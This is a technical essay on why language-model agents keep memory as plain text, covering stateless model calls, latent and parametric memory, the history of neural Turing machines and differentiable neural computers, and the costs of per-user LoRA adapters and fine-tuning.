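# Why natural-language text became the medium of language-model agent memory

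## What a language model keeps between calls, and where memory can live

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, and feeds back the results until the task is done. Agent memory is the information the program can still use after a session ends. In most agents now in use, this memory is text, such as notes, summaries, transcripts and files of project rules. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which argues for an alternative, describes the memory of production agents as "built almost exclusively from text".

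Suppose a user tells a coding agent on Monday that a project's test suite must run on Python 3.12. The agent runs the tests and fixes two of them, and the user closes the session. On Thursday the user opens a new session and asks the agent to set up an automatic test run for every code change. The agent needs the version number to do this, but nobody has mentioned it since Monday.

### One session, call by call

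The model inside the agent is a fixed mathematical function. It uses billions of weights, numbers set during training, to turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, which the model handles as an integer giving its position in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current working directory and, last, the user's message. Software converts this text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software converts those back into text.

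The model's output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and its arguments. For example, the tool might be the command line and the argument a command that starts the tests under Python 3.12. The model cannot run the command itself, so the surrounding program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the output contains no tool call. Bolin points out that one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

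The model keeps nothing from one of these calls to the next. The sentence about Python 3.12 still applies all through Monday because the program sends it with every call. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so two hundred calls include the sentence two hundred times. The prompt keeps growing, but it and the output must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

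With that sentence in the prompt, the model writes commands for Python 3.12 instead of whichever version its training or the files in its context make likely. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Why Thursday starts blank

A call draws an output $y$ from the distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $x$ is the prompt. The call reads $\theta$ but doesn't change it. If Thursday's prompt leaves out Monday's sentence, $x$ contains no trace of Monday and $\theta$ is the same as before, so the output has the same distribution as if Monday's call had never happened.

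According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, requests are stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation each time. The program may also write the model's side of the earlier conversation itself. A developer could make up an entire past session, and the model would carry on from it.

Providers also offer to store the history on their own servers. In its guide to conversation state, OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless", but it also offers conversation objects that last across sessions. Storing the history this way spares the developer some bookkeeping, but the record is still kept outside the model. When a developer chains responses on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input again at every step. Anthropic has a similar trial feature, and deletes the saved thread within an hour of its last use.

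One by-product of a call, the key-value cache, does outlive it. For every token, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) computes vectors, or lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. OpenAI explains in its guide to prompt caching that it stores these vectors, not the tokens, so that a later request with the same opening need not repeat the computation. On its recent models, the default minimum lifetime is 30 minutes, and customers can pay for 12 hours. Even if an entry from Monday survived until Thursday, the program would need to have Monday's conversation and send it again to use the entry, because the cache applies only when a new request begins with the same text.

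*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the cache as short-term memory, which is limited by the context window, the storage budget or the length of the session. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats it as working memory, except in systems that deliberately store cached states and reload them in later sessions.

Information from Monday's session could persist in two other ways. The provider could train its next model on the transcript, but this is slow and uncertain, and OpenAI rules it out for API data unless the customer agrees. Files on the user's machine also survive the session, so if the agent wrote "3.12" into a configuration file on Monday, it can find the number there on Thursday. Much of a coding agent's continuity probably comes from such files. But a requirement mentioned only in conversation is lost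 unless it is stored somewhere outside the call.

### Three forms for the same fact

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) classifies memory by where it resides and how it represents information. Token-level memory consists of discrete units outside the model that people can inspect and edit. Latent memory consists of the model's internal vectors, and parametric memory is stored in its weights. The same fact could be stored in any of these three forms, which are physically very different.

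Token-level storage is the simplest. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents how it works. On Monday the model outputs a tool call with the command `create`, a path such as `/memories/project.md`, and the text "Test suite must run on Python 3.12." The application writes that line to its own storage, and until the next session the memory is just those 35 characters on a disk. On Thursday a standing instruction in the prompt directs the model to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The model outputs a `view` call, and the application returns the lines of the file. The sentence is now among the input tokens again, and the model can use it through in-context learning. If the project later moves to Python 3.13, the model can update the file with a `str_replace` call, which replaces one string with another.

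The application could also have kept Monday's full transcript, which would be a raw record rather than a condensed note like the one-line version. A memory store (everything the agent can draw on after a session ends) may contain both. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted service in which a store is a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on the same principle.

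For latent storage, the program could save the key-value vectors that the model computed for Monday's sentence and load them into the network on Thursday. Or a trained encoder could compress the text into fewer vectors, as in *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). That encoder processes a passage and produces one vector, takes that vector as additional input to produce the next, and stops at fifteen. On Thursday the program would feed the fifteen vectors into the network at the point where it normally receives token vectors. The disk would hold a grid of numbers in which nobody could find "3.12" by eye, although *NextMem* also trains a decoder that turns the vectors back into text.

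Parametric storage changes the function itself. Fang and colleagues leave the main weights alone and give each user a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). Applied to the example, their procedure would run as follows. After Monday's session the base model extracts the fact as a dated sentence and generates practice questions from it. Some ask in different wordings which Python version the tests need. Others contain a false premise, for instance that the tests run on 3.10, and require a correction. A third group asks about matters that never came up in the session, and the right response is to decline. Training then adjusts the adapter until the model, with no notes in its prompt, gives the answers that the unadapted model gives with the notes in view. On Thursday the program loads the adapter and asks its question. The disk holds matrices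 in which the fact has no address. (The procedure does begin, all the same, by writing the fact down in a sentence.)

Zhang and colleagues put the difference into formulas. Slightly simplified, with $p$ for the instructions, $s$ for the current situation, $c$ for the retrieved memory and $\Vert$ for joining one piece of text to the next, Thursday's call is:

- with text, $\text{LLM}(\theta;\ p \,\Vert\, s \,\Vert\, c)$, where $c$ is a string of tokens;
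- with latent memory, $\text{LLM}(\theta;\ p \,\Vert\, s,\ c)$, where $c$ is a grid of $L \times d$ numbers and $L$ is far smaller than the number of tokens it replaces;
- with parametric memory, $\text{LLM}(\theta + \Delta\theta;\ p \,\Vert\, s)$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights and $c$ has vanished.

The first two calls use frozen weights, which do not change while the model is in use. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of agent memory, so memory affects behaviour through what the program retrieves and not through updates to the weights, $\theta$. By that definition, a per-user adapter would not be agent memory.

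Surveys disagree on where to draw the lines between the forms of memory. Han and colleagues count key-value caches as parametric because the cache belongs to the model's internal computation. Hu and colleagues place Titans, a network that updates some of its own weights as it runs, under latent memory. Classifying memory by what a system physically keeps is less confusing. A saved cache is then latent memory and a changed weight is parametric memory, whatever purpose either serves.

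### What counts as plain text

Plain-text memory means records in ordinary language, code or simple markup that are stored outside the model and returned to it as input tokens. Search is an awkward case for this definition because it often relies on vectors. A store on Anthropic's hosted service can hold 10,000 memories, too many to put into every prompt, and many systems find the right one using embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a model computes for a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Given a question such as "which Python version do the tests need?", the program would compute its embedding, compare it with the embeddings of all the notes, and pick the closest note.

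Such a system stores vectors but still counts as plain-text memory, because the program uses them to find a note and then copies the note's words into the prompt. If the index were lost, the program could rebuild it from the notes. *NextMem* does not count, because it feeds the vectors themselves into the network and the model works from them without converting them to text. Engineers use the word "embedding" both for search vectors, which never enter the language model, and for the vectors into which the model converts its input tokens.

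Other authors categorize memory differently. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats text records and vector indexes as separate kinds of external memory, so many ordinary note-taking agents would fall into both categories. Hu and colleagues' token-level category includes images and audio frames as well as plain text. The boundary used here includes a graph of people, projects and dates if the program inserts the relevant entries into the prompt as words.

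Codex's handling of long conversations is a borderline case. When a conversation grows too long, the current version requests a compacted replacement from OpenAI's server, whereas an earlier version used a written summary. The replacement includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Bolin does not specify whether the encrypted content is text or vectors. The difference matters little to users, because they cannot read the item either way, and readability is what most people have in mind when they praise text.

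### The question and the candidate answers

A decade ago, the prominent line of research on memory for neural networks trained them to read and write vectors in an external store, so text was not the obvious choice for agents. That research began with neural Turing machines in 2014. The agents people use now mostly keep notes in text, and people have proposed several explanations for this.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the use of frozen models to the cost and complexity of continually updating the weights. When the weights are frozen, an agent can adapt only through its external memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a single set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and has no parameter-level mechanism for telling them apart. Many of the strongest models are also available only as a service whose weights customers cannot alter. Developers can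 still attach token-level memory to these models, which Hu and colleagues list as a practical advantage.

Another explanation is that language models have already learned to use text in their prompts, so a note works as soon as someone writes it, without training a memory component. Text also suits the tools around the model, and Han and colleagues attribute its appeal to how easily developers can inspect it, edit it, embed it for search and put it back into a prompt.

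The last explanation for the use of text is that people may want to check what an agent has on file. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of where exactly in the weights a user's birthday would be, and argues that most deployed agents use inspectable stores because facts in weights are hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update.

Some of these reasons for storing memory as text could stop applying. If training separate weights for each user became cheap and reliable, expense would no longer be an objection, and scale would be much less of one. Lack of access would also be a weaker objection if a provider let customers attach their own adapters. People would still want to open a file and see "Python 3.12" in it, provided that the contents of such files are a fair guide to what the agent will do.

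## How trained differentiable memory worked

In the memory research of 2014 to 2016, researchers connected a small neural network to an array of vectors. The network had to learn through training what to store, how to encode it, where to put it, and how to find it again. A language model that writes "Test suite must run on Python 3.12" to a file has an easier task, because it already knows English and its prompt names the directory to write to. Researchers called the earlier kind of memory differentiable because gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, could train the reading and writing along with the rest of the system.

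### One step of a neural Turing machine

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes a machine with two parts, a controller and a memory. The controller is a neural network that takes in the input and produces the output. The memory is a matrix $M$ in which each row, or slot, holds one vector. Most of the experiments used 128 slots of 20 numbers each.

To read, the controller emits a key $k$, which is a vector as long as a slot, and a positive number $\beta$, the key strength. The machine compares the key with every slot by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

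$$K[u,v] = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A softmax then turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,K[k, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\,K[k, M(j)])}$$

Suppose the memory has three slots, containing (0.90, 0.44, 0), (0.10, 0, 0.99) and (0, 1, 0), and the key is (1, 0, 0). The similarities are about 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With $\beta = 5$, the exponentials are 90.0, 1.65 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. With $\beta = 1$ the weights would be 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22, and the machine would read a blend of all three slots.

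The result of the read is the weighted sum of the slots:

$$r = \sum_i w(i)\,M(i)$$

In the example, $r$ is about (0.88, 0.44, 0.02), close but not identical to the first slot. The controller receives this vector as part of its input at the next step.

Writing uses a set of weights that the machine computes in the same way. The controller also emits an erase vector $e$, with components between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a$. Every slot then changes according to

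$$M(i) \leftarrow M(i)\,[1 - w(i)\,e] + w(i)\,a$$

where the multiplication by the bracket is component by component. Suppose the write weights are again 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, $e$ is close to 1 throughout, and $a$ is (0, 0, 1). The first slot becomes about (0.03, 0.01, 0.97), so the new content has almost replaced the old. The third slot becomes (0, 0.99, 0.01). It had nothing to do with this write, but it has changed by a hundredth anyway, and such changes can add up over a long sequence.

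Searching by content is a poor way to step through a list, so the machine can also move by position. It can blend the new weights with those of the previous step, shift the result to a neighbouring slot, and sharpen it by raising each weight to a power and rescaling. Sharpening counteracts the blur that shifting causes. If the machine divides its shift 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 between moving back, staying and moving forward, a focus on one slot spreads over three. Squaring those weights and rescaling them raises the middle one from 0.8 to 0.97.

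### Why every operation had to be smooth

An ordinary computer reads one address at a time. Graves and colleagues made access "blurry" instead, because gradient descent requires calculating how the error would change if each weight in the controller changed slightly. That calculation has to run backwards from the output through the read, the slot weights and the key.

If the right answer in the example was in the second slot, raising that slot's similarity from 0.10 to 0.11 would lift its weight from 0.0178 to 0.0187. The output would move slightly towards the right answer, and training could push the key further in that direction. A machine that returned only the best match would keep returning the first slot until the second slot's similarity passed 0.9. Until then, small changes to the key would not change the output, so the gradient would be zero and training could not improve the key.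 Writing has to be smooth too, because an error at step 50 may come from something the controller wrote at step 3, and training needs a gradient to correct it.

### What the first machine learned

Graves and colleagues tested the neural Turing machine on small algorithmic tasks against an LSTM, a standard recurrent network of the time, which stores its memory in its internal state. In the copying task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it. Training used sequences of up to 20 vectors. The neural Turing machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back a place. The LSTM's copies broke down soon after length 20. Plots of the weights showed that the neural Turing machine wrote each vector to the next slot, then returned to the start and read the slots in order,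 much as a programmer would.

In associative recall, the network received a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that followed it. The neural Turing machine reached close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, an error the LSTM had not reached after a million. The machine also learned to sort 20 vectors by priority and output the top 16. When it had to repeat a sequence more times than in training, it kept copying fairly well but did not count the repeats correctly, so it failed to stop at the right point.

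All this memory was short-lived because the experimenters reset the slots before every sequence. They compared the machine to human working memory. In today's terms, it was more like a context window than a file that persists between sessions.

### Memory networks and sentences in slots

At about the same time, Weston, Chopra and Bordes at Facebook wanted a long-term store that could serve as a knowledge base for answering questions (*Memory Networks*, 2014). *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes the simplest version. The system puts each incoming sentence, unprocessed, into an empty slot. A trained scoring function picks the slot that best fits the question, then a second slot that best fits the question and the first slot together. Another component ranks single words as possible answers. To answer "Where is the football?", for example, the system needs both "John is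 in the playground" and "John picked up the football".

This version did not learn how to write to memory, and a slot could hold a sentence. Of the designs from these years, it comes closest to the text memory of present agents. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) loaded Freebase, a large database of facts, into memory and trained the network to query it. It then added facts from a second collection, Reverb, to test whether the network could use them without retraining.

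Picking the single best slot blocks the gradient, as in the example above. Training therefore needed labels showing which sentences supported each answer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the hard choice with a softmax and trained on questions and answers alone. Their network turns each sentence into a vector $m_i$ for matching and a vector $c_i$ for reading. With $u$ as the vector for the question, it computes

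$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u^{\top} m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\,c_i$$

and adds $o$ to $u$ before searching again. Each such search is called a hop.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* tested its model on bAbI, the 20 sets of artificial stories and questions introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, which use a vocabulary of fewer than 200 words. With 1,000 training questions per task, the average error was 12.6%, against 6.7% for a memory network trained with labels showing which sentences supported each answer. On questions that need two supporting facts, adding a second hop, or read of the memory, cut the error from 62.0% to 15.6%.

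Sukhbaatar and colleagues noted that their memory was analogous to the attention mechanism that translation systems had begun to use. Transformers read their own key and value vectors in essentially the same way, so every mainstream language model now contains the reading half of differentiable memory. Most agents don't have a trained mechanism for writing to memory.

### The differentiable neural computer

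Graves, Wayne and colleagues described the most ambitious of these machines in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, published in *Nature* in October 2016. They listed three faults of the neural Turing machine. Its blocks of stored data could overlap, it could not free used slots, and it lost the order of its writes whenever it jumped to another part of the memory.

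Their differentiable neural computer (DNC) kept the content search but replaced the shifts between neighbouring slots. It gives every slot a usage value between 0 and 1, which rises when the machine writes there and can fall after a read, so that the write head can find free space. For $N$ slots, a separate $N \times N$ table records the order in which the machine wrote to them, and a read head can follow that order forwards or backwards. Wayne and Graves (2016) explain in their plain-language account, *Differentiable neural computers*, that when they say the controller "can" do something or "makes choices", they mean behaviour learned in training by comparing the machine's answers with correct ones.

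On bAbI, the best DNC had an average error of 3.8% and failed two of the 20 tasks, meaning its error on them was above 5%. The best earlier network trained on all the tasks at once had an average error of 7.5% and failed six. The researchers also trained DNCs on random graphs and then tested them on part of the London Underground map. The input was a list of 84 connections such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central". Given a starting station and seven lines to follow in turn, the DNC named every stop correctly 98.8% of the time. An LSTM did not get past the first, easiest lesson of this route-following task. The DNC found a shortest route of four steps only 55.3% of the time. On an invented family tree, it answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relations such as "maternal great uncle" correctly.

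These were strong results for 2016, but the problems were small. The memory never had more than 512 slots. Graves and colleagues hoped to scale it to thousands or millions, so that a system could keep acquiring knowledge without changing its weights.

### The expense of touching every slot

Smooth access means that every read and write involves the whole memory. Training also takes more storage, because the straightforward way to send errors back through a sequence is to keep a copy of the memory from every step. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) measured the storage and time required in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*. Over a sequence of 100 steps, training a neural Turing machine took about 30 MiB with 64 slots and 29 GiB with 64,000. At a million slots, a single forward and backward pass took 12 seconds.

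Rae and colleagues had the network read only the few slots closest to the key, typically four or eight, and write to equally few. It found the closest slots quickly using the kind of index that many text stores now use to search embeddings. This cut the 12 seconds to 7 milliseconds. The gradient passed only through the selected slots, but the network learned to copy about as well as the dense versions and learned recall and sorting faster. A sparse DNC with 2,000 slots ran over 400 times faster than the original. Computational demands were a serious obstacle for the first designs, but by 2016 they were no longer a fundamental one. Even so, Rae and colleagues wrote that memory-augmented networks had had "limited success in real world application".

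### Runs that failed to learn

The controller and the memory had to learn together from random starting weights. Results varied widely between training runs, and the published scores often came from the best run. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the one with the lowest training error. Graves and colleagues trained 20 DNCs on bAbI, and the 3.8% figure comes from the best one. They also found that every experiment except bAbI required a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult lessons.

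The neural Turing machine was hard for outsiders to reproduce. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions. Some learned slowly, and in others the gradients sometimes became invalid numbers and training collapsed. The original paper had not specified the memory's starting contents, and five of the seven versions used random numbers. Collier and Beel compared random numbers, a tiny constant in every position, and values learned by the network, with ten runs of each. On the copying task, the constant led to near-zero error about 3.5 times faster than the learned values, and the random version did not solve the task in the time allowed. With the constant, their machine learned all three tasks they tried from the original paper's five. They conjectured that random starting contents might leave the memory in states that training had not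 covered.

Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, studied why DNCs with identical settings learned in some runs but not others. They measured how much the memory contributed to the answers and found that it contributed almost nothing in the failed runs. They assumed this happened because the controller is connected directly to the output and can make quick early progress alone, while the memory returns noise until it contains something useful.

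They then weakened the direct connection by randomly switching off parts of it during training. In a DNC without the table of links, this cut the mean error from 17.6% to 9.7%. That fits their explanation but does not prove it, since random switching-off is also a general remedy for overfitting. Adding a standard method of keeping signals in a steady range brought the error down to 6.3%. A further version with a second controller, which processed the story backwards, did better still. Their figures for bAbI show how far the best run could be from a typical one:

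| Network | Error of best run (%) | Mean error and spread (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original DNC | 3.8 | 16.7 ± 7.6 |
| Sparse DNC of Rae and colleagues | 2.9 | 6.4 ± 2.5 |
| Improved DNC of Franke and colleagues | 3.6 | 6.3 ± 2.7 |
| The same, with a backward controller | 2.8 | 3.2 ± 0.5 |

The original DNC's mean comes from 20 runs and those of Franke and colleagues from five, so the spreads are only roughly comparable.

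Another repair came from *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019), which found that the links between successive writes blurred as the DNC updated them, and that a trained network then hardly used them. Sharpening the links and properly wiping freed slots made training substantially faster. *MEMO* (2020), another memory architecture, solved all 20 bAbI tasks. Work on the DNC has continued, for example in *A brain-inspired memory transformation based differentiable neural computer for reasoning-based question answering*, alongside newer designs such as Titans.

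By 2020 researchers had fixed much of what went wrong on these benchmarks, so training difficulties don't fully explain why trained memory lost out. Results on ordinary text were less impressive. Franke and colleagues also tried their networks on CNN news articles, where the task was to fill in a missing name. Without tuning for the task, the better network got 69.8% right, while the best specialized system in their comparison got 77.9%. The network also had to learn to read from those articles, helped only by ready-made word vectors, before its memory was useful.

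### Contents that fit one network

A DNC's controller develops its own code for storing information during training, and people can't read that code by looking at the numbers. To see what the machine had stored about the Underground, Graves and colleagues had to train a separate decoder on 40,000 examples, each pairing a vector the DNC had written with the connection it had just received. The decoder showed that the machine put each connection in its own slot. In a block-moving puzzle, a similar decoder showed that the memory contained a plan. The decoder could predict the machine's first move with 89% accuracy from what the machine had stored when it received the goal, many steps before it could act.

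The code was also specific to one set of trained weights. The same DNC handled bigger graphs when it was given a larger memory than it had in training. But a second DNC, trained from another random start, would have had no reason to develop the same code, so it probably could not have read slots copied from the first. This follows from how the training works; the *Nature* paper did not test it. Correcting even one wrong connection in the stored map would have been awkward. An engineer would have had to find the slot with the decoder and then get a replacement vector, most easily by giving the corrected connection to the same controller and letting it write the slot again.

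## Why fixed weights and closed services pushed memory outside the model

A differentiable neural computer had to learn to interpret its input and use its memory at the same time. By 2020 large language models could already interpret text, so a developer could give one a fact by putting it in the prompt. The companies that ran the strongest models offered few other ways to add memory. This restriction only partly explains the use of text, because developers with full access to a model's weights often choose it too.

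### Adapting to a prompt without training

Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a language model to do a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They built GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to find out whether a large enough model could do without fine-tuning. They never fine-tuned it, and for each test they put solved examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, followed by the new question.

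On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples in its prompt, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with more. The examples nearly tripled its score without changing its weights. T5-11B, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, scored 37.4%, or 44.7% with extra pre-training aimed at question answering.

This result is about adapting to a task rather than remembering facts, since the examples did not contain the answers to the test questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. CoQA is closer to agent memory. In it, a model answers questions about a passage in its prompt, much as an agent would use a note saying that the tests need Python 3.12. GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 on CoQA without any solved examples, while its predecessor, GPT-2, had scored 55.

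Larger models made much better use of examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, solved examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about ten points but lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy by almost 20. Text in a prompt would have been a much weaker form of memory for the small models of a few years earlier.

GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A developer with more material than that had to store it elsewhere and choose what to send.

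### Text in, text out

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as an online service without releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out" and told developers they could "program" it with a few examples. It gave three reasons for not releasing the models: revenue would help pay for its research, few organizations could run models of that size, and it could cut off customers who misused a service but couldn't take back published weights.

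This ruled out most of the memory designs of the previous decade. A developer could not connect GPT-3 to a neural Turing machine's slots, because the interface offered no way to feed the vector from each read into the network or to send gradients back through it during training. Customers also could not insert the fifteen vectors that *NextMem* produces, or save a key-value cache to disk and load it a week later, but they could add a sentence to the prompt.

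The service never closed off the weights completely. The launch announcement also said that customers could improve results by training on their own examples, so developers could change the model on the provider's terms.

### One copy of the weights for everyone

Providers have their own reason to keep the weights the same for all customers. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, each token passes from layer to layer as a vector of 8,192 numbers. Such a model has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. To produce a single token, the hardware has to move nearly all of this data from memory to its arithmetic units, which do very little computation with each weight.

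If 50 users are waiting for their next token, the provider can stack their 50 vectors as the rows of one matrix $X$. The hardware then computes $XW$ for each of the model's weight matrices $W$, so it reads the weights once to produce a token for each of the 50 users. This is called batching. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) builds on serving systems in which a new request joins the running batch as soon as there is room and leaves when its answer is complete.

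The users' prompts don't need to have anything in common, because everything specific to a user is in $X$ and in that user's key-value cache. One prompt may contain notes about a Python project and another a list of food allergies. Text memory therefore works with batching without any change to the system.

If every user had a different $W$, the hardware could no longer read the weights once for many users. Sheng and colleagues measured the effect on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The GPU handled 2.04 requests per second with five customized versions stored as complete copies, and 8.05 with a system that kept one shared copy and stored the five customizations separately. With 100 complete copies, it ran out of memory. For the larger model above, complete copies for a million users would take up 140 petabytes.

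### What a million adapters would take

Nobody would seriously propose a complete copy for each user, because a LoRA adapter is much smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix $W$ alone and train two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the correction. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$h = xW + xAB$$

If $W$ has $d_\text{in}$ rows and $d_\text{out}$ columns, $A$ is $d_\text{in} \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times d_\text{out}$, where $r$ is called the rank. The adapter has $r(d_\text{in} + d_\text{out})$ parameters, which is far fewer than the $d_\text{in} \times d_\text{out}$ in $W$ when $r$ is small. With a rank of 4 on two matrices per layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customized GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.

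The same formula gives the size of a rank-16 adapter for the 80-layer model. Each layer has four attention matrices. The model uses 8 key-value heads of size 128, so its key and value matrices each have only 8 × 128 = 1,024 columns.

| Attention matrix | Size | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 × 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Key | 8,192 × 1,024 | 147,456 |
| Value | 8,192 × 1,024 | 147,456 |
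| Output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Total per layer | | 819,200 |

Over 80 layers this comes to about 65.5 million parameters, or 131 MB at two bytes each. A million users would need 131 TB. If each user had 8 KB of notes instead, about 1,300 words, the total would be 8 GB.

That is a ratio of about 16,000 to 1, but it overstates text's advantage, partly because the adapter can hold far more than 8 KB. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters can store at least two bits per parameter, which would be about 16 MB here. A rank-1 adapter would take up 8 MB and could hold about 1 MB by the same measure, although the rank-1 adapters in that study reached two bits per parameter only after thousands of training steps.

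The comparison also changes once a request is running. Eight kilobytes of English is about 2,000 tokens. For each token, the model saves a key and a value of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers:

$$2 \times 1{,}024 \times 80 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 328\ \text{KB}$$

The notes therefore take up about 655 MB of GPU memory during a call, five times as much as the adapter, even though they need very little storage space as text. Unless a cached copy is available, the hardware also has to process all 2,000 tokens before the model can start to answer.

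Serving many adapters at once is also feasible. Sheng and colleagues compute $xW$ for the whole batch together and add each user's $xAB$ separately. Standard software can't combine different users' adapters in one multiplication, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes, so Sheng and colleagues wrote their own GPU code for the $xAB$ terms. Their system keeps the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. With 2,000 adapters for the 7-billion-weight model, one GPU handled 7.61 requests per second, about 5% fewer than with five adapters. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 fine-tuned models to thousands of users from a single GPU.

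In *S-LoRA*, main memory limited how many adapters a machine could hold. The largest machine tested had 670 GB, enough for about 5,000 adapters of 131 MB each. A million adapters would fill about 200 such machines, or they could stay on disk until needed, as they do in the system behind *LoRA Land*. A company with a million paying customers could afford either option. Batching different adapters was awkward when Hu and colleagues published their method in 2021, and this may well have influenced how the first services developed. Since 2023, that difficulty has been a weak reason to avoid per-user weights.

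Creating and updating the adapters is harder. Each new fact requires training examples, a training run, and a check that the model learned the fact without getting worse at anything else, whereas with text memory the program writes a line to a file. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) mentions newer methods in which a separate network generates an adapter directly from a text, which might remove the need for a training run for each fact.

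### Fine-tuning as the way into the weights

OpenAI opened fine-tuning to all its API customers in December 2021. *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) says that a developer could start a run with a single command and a file of examples, and that the benefits began to show with fewer than 100 examples. One customer, Keeper Tax, came close to continual learning. Its software finds tax write-offs in people's financial transactions, and every week the company added about 500 new examples and retrained its model. The model's accuracy rose from 85% to 93%.

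The model presumably got better at classifying transactions in general. A weekly training schedule would be too slow for a user who mentions Python 3.12 on Monday and needs the agent to know it on Thursday. If the project moved to 3.13 the week after, the developer would have to train the model again and then make sure that it no longer gave the old version number.

OpenAI extended fine-tuning to GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and thousands of organizations used it. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* reports that in early tests, a fine-tuned version could match GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* recommends fine-tuning for changing how a model behaves and retrieval for extending what it knows. Retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. The programmer Simon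 Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI giving the same advice. Sanders calls fine-tuning "less reliable for factual recall" and compares putting knowledge in the prompt to taking an exam with open notes.

Independent tests supported this. *FineTuneBench* (2024) used the commercial fine-tuning services for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to teach them new facts and update old ones, such as medical guidelines. On questions meant to test whether the updates had generalized, average accuracy was 19%. The two Gemini models learned neither new facts nor updates. Since adapters have plenty of capacity, lack of space probably doesn't explain the low scores. The training examples or the services' training methods are more likely causes, and a procedure like Fang and colleagues', which trains on many differently worded questions about each fact, might do better.

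Fine-tuning was cheap on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists a training price of $25 per million tokens in August 2024, so one pass over a hundred examples of 100 tokens each would have cost 25 cents. If a million users each had one new fact a day, and each fact required that much training, the cost would have been $250,000 a day, whereas storing a million extra sentences costs almost nothing.

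### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

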